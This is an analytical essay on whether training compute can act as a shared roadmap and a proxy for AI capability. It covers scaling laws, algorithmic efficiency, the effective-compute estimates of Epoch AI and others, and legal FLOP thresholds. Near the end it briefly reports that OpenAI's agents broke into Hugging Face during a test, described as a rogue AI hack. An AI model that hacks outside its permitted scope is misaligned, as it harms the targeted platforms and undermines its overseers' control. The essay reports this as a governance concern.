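The plans cover a much shorter period than the chip industry's fifteen-year roadmaps. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. If the trend holds, the computing power used in leading training runs will grow almost 30-fold in that time, so a company has to commit its money long before it knows what the site will be able to train.

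Money is the main limit on the growth of computing power. The 2001 chip roadmap assumed that the market for chips would grow 15 percent a year. Spending by the largest data-centre owners has been growing about 70 percent a year, and Epoch AI expects total investment in AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Once the leading companies use most of the supply, they could keep quadrupling their computing power each year only if total investment more than doubled every year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would pass $7 trillion by 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

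Antitrust law may also limit joint planning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for an antitrust waiver so that AI companies can coordinate on safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). If companies think they need a waiver for that, they would probably hesitate to publish a joint schedule of how much computing power each will use. The chip roadmaps avoided this problem because they set technical targets and let each company decide how much to build.

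### Which properties compute shares with transistor count

Outsiders cannot count the compute for most closed models, so it fails the first property. This could change more easily for compute than for benchmarks, because the companies that rent out the chips have records of the operations. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both counts, one from the machines and one from the model, and investigate when they differ. Model H suggests that regulators would have to sort through many innocent discrepancies.

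Computing power fully has the second property. Zero operations means no training, and a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP followed by one of 4 × 10^24 adds up to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, as long as both are counted by the same rules.

Developers also control compute more directly than engineers controlled transistor count. Putting more transistors on a chip took new materials and machines that might not work, but a company can increase compute by renting more chips if it has the money and chips are available.

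Compute works as a shared plan for the two or three years it takes to build a data centre, but a fifteen-year schedule at the present rate is impossible. Fivefold growth every year would multiply training compute by about 30 billion over that period. If chips' performance per dollar kept improving by 49 percent a year, it would increase only 400-fold.

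## Can a measure of inputs stand in for a measure of AI capability?

Computing power, counted in FLOP, has a better unit than any measure of what AI models can do, and analysts and legislators already use it to infer ability. It works poorly for comparing recent models, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from each operation, and nobody can tell how much more without testing the finished model. Compute is more useful for explaining growth over decades and for deciding which developers a law should cover.

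### Four conditions

An input can stand in for an output if four conditions hold:

1. More of the input reliably brings more of the output.
2. The conversion rate, meaning the output that each unit of input brings, stays the same or changes predictably.
3. No one can raise the output by another route that leaves the input unchanged.
4. The link survives when someone turns the input into a target or a limit.

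Transistor count was a good enough stand-in for computer speed until about 2005. Smaller transistors were also faster, and speed rose by a similar factor with each generation. Designers gained further speed by dividing a processor's work into shorter steps, but they did this alongside each new generation of transistors, so a forecaster could ignore it. Chipmakers had little to gain from padding the count, since buyers could time a program themselves. Then voltages stopped falling, and within a few years the same increase in transistor count brought a different gain in speed, while the count kept rising.

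### From compute to loss

Compute is linked to AI capability in two steps, from compute to pretraining loss and from loss to useful ability. A scaling law describes the first step with an empirical formula for how loss falls as developers add parameters, text and compute. A team at OpenAI that included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish published the best-known early version in 2020. They trained language models of many sizes and found that loss was proportional to compute raised to a small negative power, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

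In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used a formula that separates the model's size from its data:

loss = L_min + B / D^β + G / P^γ

Here D is the number of tokens in the training text, P is the number of parameters, and L_min is the loss that no amount of either can remove. The other symbols are fitted constants. Training compute C is roughly proportional to D × P. If β and γ are equal, the best way to spend 100 times as much compute is to use ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, which divides both of the last two terms by 10^β. In terms of compute, with k as another constant:

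loss − L_min = k × C^(−β/2)

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) reports that estimates of the exponent on compute mostly lie between 0.05 and 0.15. The table shows how much the exact value matters. Its last column assumes that compute keeps growing fivefold a year.

| Exponent | Fall in avoidable loss from 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve avoidable loss | Years needed |
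|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11 percent | 1 million times | 8.6 |
| 0.10 | 21 percent | 1,000 times | 4.3 |
| 0.15 | 29 percent | 100 times | 2.9 |

The 2020 scaling law implied that most extra compute should go to larger models, while Hoffmann's team concluded in 2022 that training text should grow in proportion to parameters. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion, although training the two took about the same compute. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, accordingly treats scaling laws mainly as a guide to dividing compute between model size and data.

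The law's exponent varies with the task, the type of model and the data set, as Douglas and Verstyuk point out, and Weng warns that fitting the law to real training runs is tricky. The law also assumes that developers can find enough new text. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum analysis, expects leading models of 2028 to need 4.5 times as much text as they will have. Within those limits, a company that keeps its methods fixed can predict fairly well how far its loss will fall if it adds compute.

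### From loss to ability

The link between loss and useful ability is much weaker. OpenAI's o3 scored far higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, and the gain in capability for a given reduction in loss also varies among Anthropic's recent models. By the figures in 机器之心, Anthropic's capability index rose 4.7 points from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 while loss fell by 0.002, then 4.8 points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 while loss fell by 0.011. Each unit of reduction in loss therefore brought about five times as many points in the earlier step, though rounding makes that ratio imprecise. 机器之心 also reports that METR's analysis of OpenAI's curve found no speed-up in the ECI to match the much faster fall in loss since early 2026.

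Relating compute directly to ability, without going through loss, does no better. A 2025 forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, proposed the rule in its title and predicted a time horizon of about two and a half months for a model trained with 10^31 FLOP. By the same rule, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have a horizon of well under an hour. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, and at least one outside analyst thinks Anthropic trained it with less than 10^26 FLOP.

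The rule's predicted growth rate also became too low. If compute grows fivefold a year, the rule predicts that time horizons will grow threefold a year, which matches what METR measured before 2024. Since then, horizons have grown about tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the faster progress roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which gave developers a way to raise scores besides enlarging pretraining runs.

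### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

One way to keep compute as a stand-in for capability is to correct it for better methods. The correction is algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed result has fallen. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured it for image recognition. They found that matching the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, which means the compute needed halved every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have cut the cost of compute by a factor of only 11.

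Estimates for language models show faster progress and are far less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects figures from Ho and colleagues, from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and from Scher, and adds its own best guess. The last column compounds each central estimate over five years.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Range | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
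| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | 240 times |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 | 240 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2 to 50 | 7,800 times |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 | 3.2 million times |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 100,000 times |

Most of the uncertainty comes from missing data, because companies rarely publish their compute and benchmarks saturate too soon to cover many years. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain gives an absurd improvement in efficiency of 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year. The gap reflects differences between the two companies' methods and data at the time, rather than a month of progress. Whitfill argues that ignoring such differences could make the estimated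 growth rate several times too high or too low.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this efficiency factor. If a developer uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP with methods that are 3.3 times as efficient as last year's, the model has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP in last year's units. This sounds like a measure of input, but the efficiency factor has to come from a measure of output. Write f(C) for the capability that the old methods reach with compute C, and suppose that the new model reaches capability K with compute C_new. Then:

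efficiency factor = f⁻¹(K) / C_new

effective compute = C_new × f⁻¹(K) / C_new = f⁻¹(K)

The developer's actual compute cancels out, leaving the compute that the old methods would have needed to reach K. This quantity is a capability score expressed in FLOP. A developer who reached the same K with 6 × 10^25 FLOP would have a lower efficiency factor, 1.7, but the same effective compute.

It is therefore circular to argue that models have improved because their effective compute has risen. Effective compute also has the faults of whichever output measure is used for K. The change from GPT-4o to o1 has an efficiency factor of about one if K is pretraining loss, but a large one if K is a capability index, because o1 scored far higher. Small errors in K also become large errors in effective compute, because loss responds weakly to compute. A 5 percent fall in avoidable loss is equivalent to using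 2.8 times as much compute if the scaling exponent is 0.05, and 1.4 times as much if it is 0.15.

The calculation is most reliable when the result is an old one, like AlexNet's accuracy, because the tester only has to confirm that the new model is at least as good. But for a new model that is better than any before it, the tester has to extrapolate the old methods' curve to a training size at which nobody ever used them.

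If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. Epoch AI doubts that the two models' designs differ enough to explain such a gain and suspects that much of it came from better training text, including text written by other models. DistilBERT, for example, was trained to imitate a larger model and kept 97 percent of its ability with 3 percent of the compute. But its developers needed the larger model first, so this method, called distillation, reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability without showing how to reach a higher one.

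### Algorithms that work better at scale

Even with a perfect measure of output, the efficiency factor of an algorithm varies with the size of the training run, because many improvements help large runs more than small ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* contrasts two improvements. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, helped the small networks of 2016 and still helps today's. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, brought little benefit until models became large.

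Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP, and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and newer algorithms. The company can work out the efficiency gain from the newer algorithms by testing the 2026 model or by running the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale.

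| | The 2026 model | 2026 algorithms at 2025 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used | 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match it | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Efficiency gain | 3.3 times | 2.5 times |

Both answers are correct for the same year of research. Davidson is concerned with a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems repeatedly improve AI software, getting better at it each time, without many more chips. Because chips are roughly fixed in this scenario, the smaller gain is the relevant one, and a forecaster who uses the larger one will overestimate the chance of an explosion. Davidson thinks the error is small because companies probably measure efficiency every few months. That is plausible, since compute growing fivefold a year grows only 1.5-fold in three months.

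The efficiency gain from a better algorithm can depend heavily on how much compute is used. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* summarises experiments in which researchers trained small models with and without particular improvements. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older kind of network for text, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Each tenfold rise in compute multiplied its advantage by about 2.6. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. Improvements that worked equally well at every size together gave a gain of less than tenfold.

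The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the largest figure is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. If it is roughly right, much of what analysts had counted as better algorithms came from using a few old ideas with more compute. Compute then matters more than the yearly efficiency estimates suggest, but multiplying it by an efficiency factor that depends only on the date will not measure capability correctly.

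### The case for inputs

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, nevertheless uses effective compute as its main variable. Its reasons are that scaling laws predict performance from compute, that AI research has repeatedly favoured general methods that exploit more computation, and that few other factors rival compute, corrected for software, in predictive power. Effective compute also connects ability to money:

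cost of one effective FLOP per year = 1 / (H × S)

Here H is the number of operations that a dollar's worth of chips can perform in a year, and S is the number of effective operations that each real operation counts for. An H100 chip that costs about $30,000 can perform roughly 10^18 FLOP per dollar each year. An economist can therefore combine a forecast of investment with assumptions about H and S to simulate how much effective compute the world will have. Benchmarks don't allow this, because points on a scale such as the ECI can't be bought the way chips can.

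*GATE* also lets a finished model gain ability by computing for longer when it answers. Multiplying that computation by ι has the same effect as multiplying training compute by ι^(1/m), where m is between 1 and 2. With m = 2, a hundredfold increase is equivalent to ten times as much training compute. *GATE* limits this gain because no amount of answering time can make up for too small a training run. It acknowledges that its model ignores the supply and quality of data and reduces all algorithmic progress to one number that doesn't vary with scale. These simplifications are reasonable for an economic simulation, but they assume away most of the problems with the conversion rate.

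Douglas and Verstyuk offer better evidence, because they compare inputs with outputs over five decades. They estimated the computing power installed in the United States each year from official figures for investment, depreciation and the price of computing. For labour they counted computer scientists and systems analysts. Their outputs were AI papers, AI patents, chess ratings, scores on one language benchmark and one image benchmark, and an index that combines 8,858 pairs of tasks and data sets. They related these with a standard formula from economics:

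output = A × (computing power)^0.2 × (researchers)^0.8

A is a constant for each output that aligns the scales. The exponents come from American accounts for the research industry, where pay makes up about 80 percent of the value that firms add, and were not chosen to fit the AI data. Computing power doubled about every two years, which is about 32-fold growth in a decade. Raising 32 to the power 0.2 gives 2, and papers and patents did double about every ten years.

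Benchmark performance grew faster, doubling every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that this happened because AI's share of all computing rose. Nvidia's revenue, for example, rose from 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. If the computing power used for AI doubled every six months, as one study found for large training runs from 2010 to 2022, the formula gives a doubling of performance every two and a half years, which is consistent with the benchmarks.

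The result supports a long-run link between computing power and AI research, but it gives little evidence about ability. Papers and patents can be counted directly, but the counts measure how much research people published. Benchmarks come closer to measuring ability, but their doubling times depend on the scale chosen. The paper treats a chess rating as the logarithm of performance, for instance, and a different choice would have produced a different growth rate and a worse fit. Any two series that grow steadily for decades will also track each other closely, whether or not one causes the other.

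The formula also implies that doubling the number of researchers raises output by 74 percent, while doubling computing power raises it by 15 percent. If AI agents do more of the research, a company can add researchers by adding computing power, and the division between the two inputs, which was used to set the exponents, no longer holds.

### Most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that people generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and some of them with much less. xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate.

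McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms. Kaplan went further the same day. According to 机器之心, he expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. Both helped write the 2020 scaling law, and their views are compatible with it. The law describes what happens when a developer adds compute without changing its methods, and Anthropic's methods have changed quickly.

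The disclosure has gaps. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not simply move the work to a later stage. But the word "most" in the disclosure allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* had earlier estimated about 1.3 × 10^27 for Mythos 5, which is consistent with the statement. A smaller Claude may also have learned from a larger one whose compute is not counted in the smaller model's total.

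Even so, the statement is credible because it runs against Anthropic's interests. The company gave competitors information it had kept private, and it expects a stricter compute threshold to affect it more than most developers. Anthropic had hinted at this earlier. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a writer who reports hearing from the company that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

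### Thresholds in law

Legislators use compute to decide which developers must follow special rules. The EU sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act set it at 10^26. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

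Rules based on a compute threshold can apply before a model exists, because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, whereas a benchmark can only test a finished model. The threshold only has to pick out the developers that deserve a closer look, and evaluators can then test how dangerous each model is.

However, the number becomes a less reliable guide to ability each year as software improves. Suppose that legislators in 2025 wanted to cover the ability that 10^26 FLOP could then produce. The table shows the threshold they would need in later years to cover the same ability, for several rates of software progress within Epoch AI's range.

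| Yearly software progress | Equivalent line in 2026 (FLOP) | Equivalent line in 2027 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10 times | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 50 times | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

Anthropic supported SB 53 with a threshold of 10^26 as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. That tenfold reduction matches one year of progress at Epoch AI's best guess, so the new threshold could be out of date as quickly as the old one. A lower threshold would also cover much weaker models from developers with less efficient methods, which is why Anthropic's proposal applies only to large companies.

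The argument became urgent after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's SB 53 did not cover the incident. McCandlish attributes this to the law's relying on the compute threshold alone. OpenAI had opposed the law, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company asked the state to strengthen it after the break-in. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements its law will also affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

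International agreements would face a harder version of the problem. Several proposals rely on monitoring large groups of chips so that no country can secretly train a dangerous model. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100 chips for 100 days, and a run of 10^25 takes about 2,900. backslashN worries that unmonitored groups of chips may soon be enough to train such a model. Nesov replies that this depends on the scale at which dangerous abilities appear. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since would cut that to about 10^26, which is still a large run.

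Research on scale also gives governments a reason to keep restricting compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the history of these algorithms as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress will fail unless governments also limit compute. If a few known ideas become more valuable as training runs grow, a ban on new ideas would do little to slow AI progress unless the runs also stopped growing.

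In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose auditing a company's whole supply of compute instead of counting single training runs. Their example company spends 64 percent of its compute on research into new capabilities and 19 percent on serving customers. They estimate that capping the research share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The cap would also prevent several ways of getting around a limit on single runs, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning would all count towards it.

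The conversion rate would remain unknown, so a company with better algorithms could still make faster progress under the same cap. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as research. In the example, the company trains on 2 percent of the computing it does for customers, and a company short of research compute would have a reason to raise that share.
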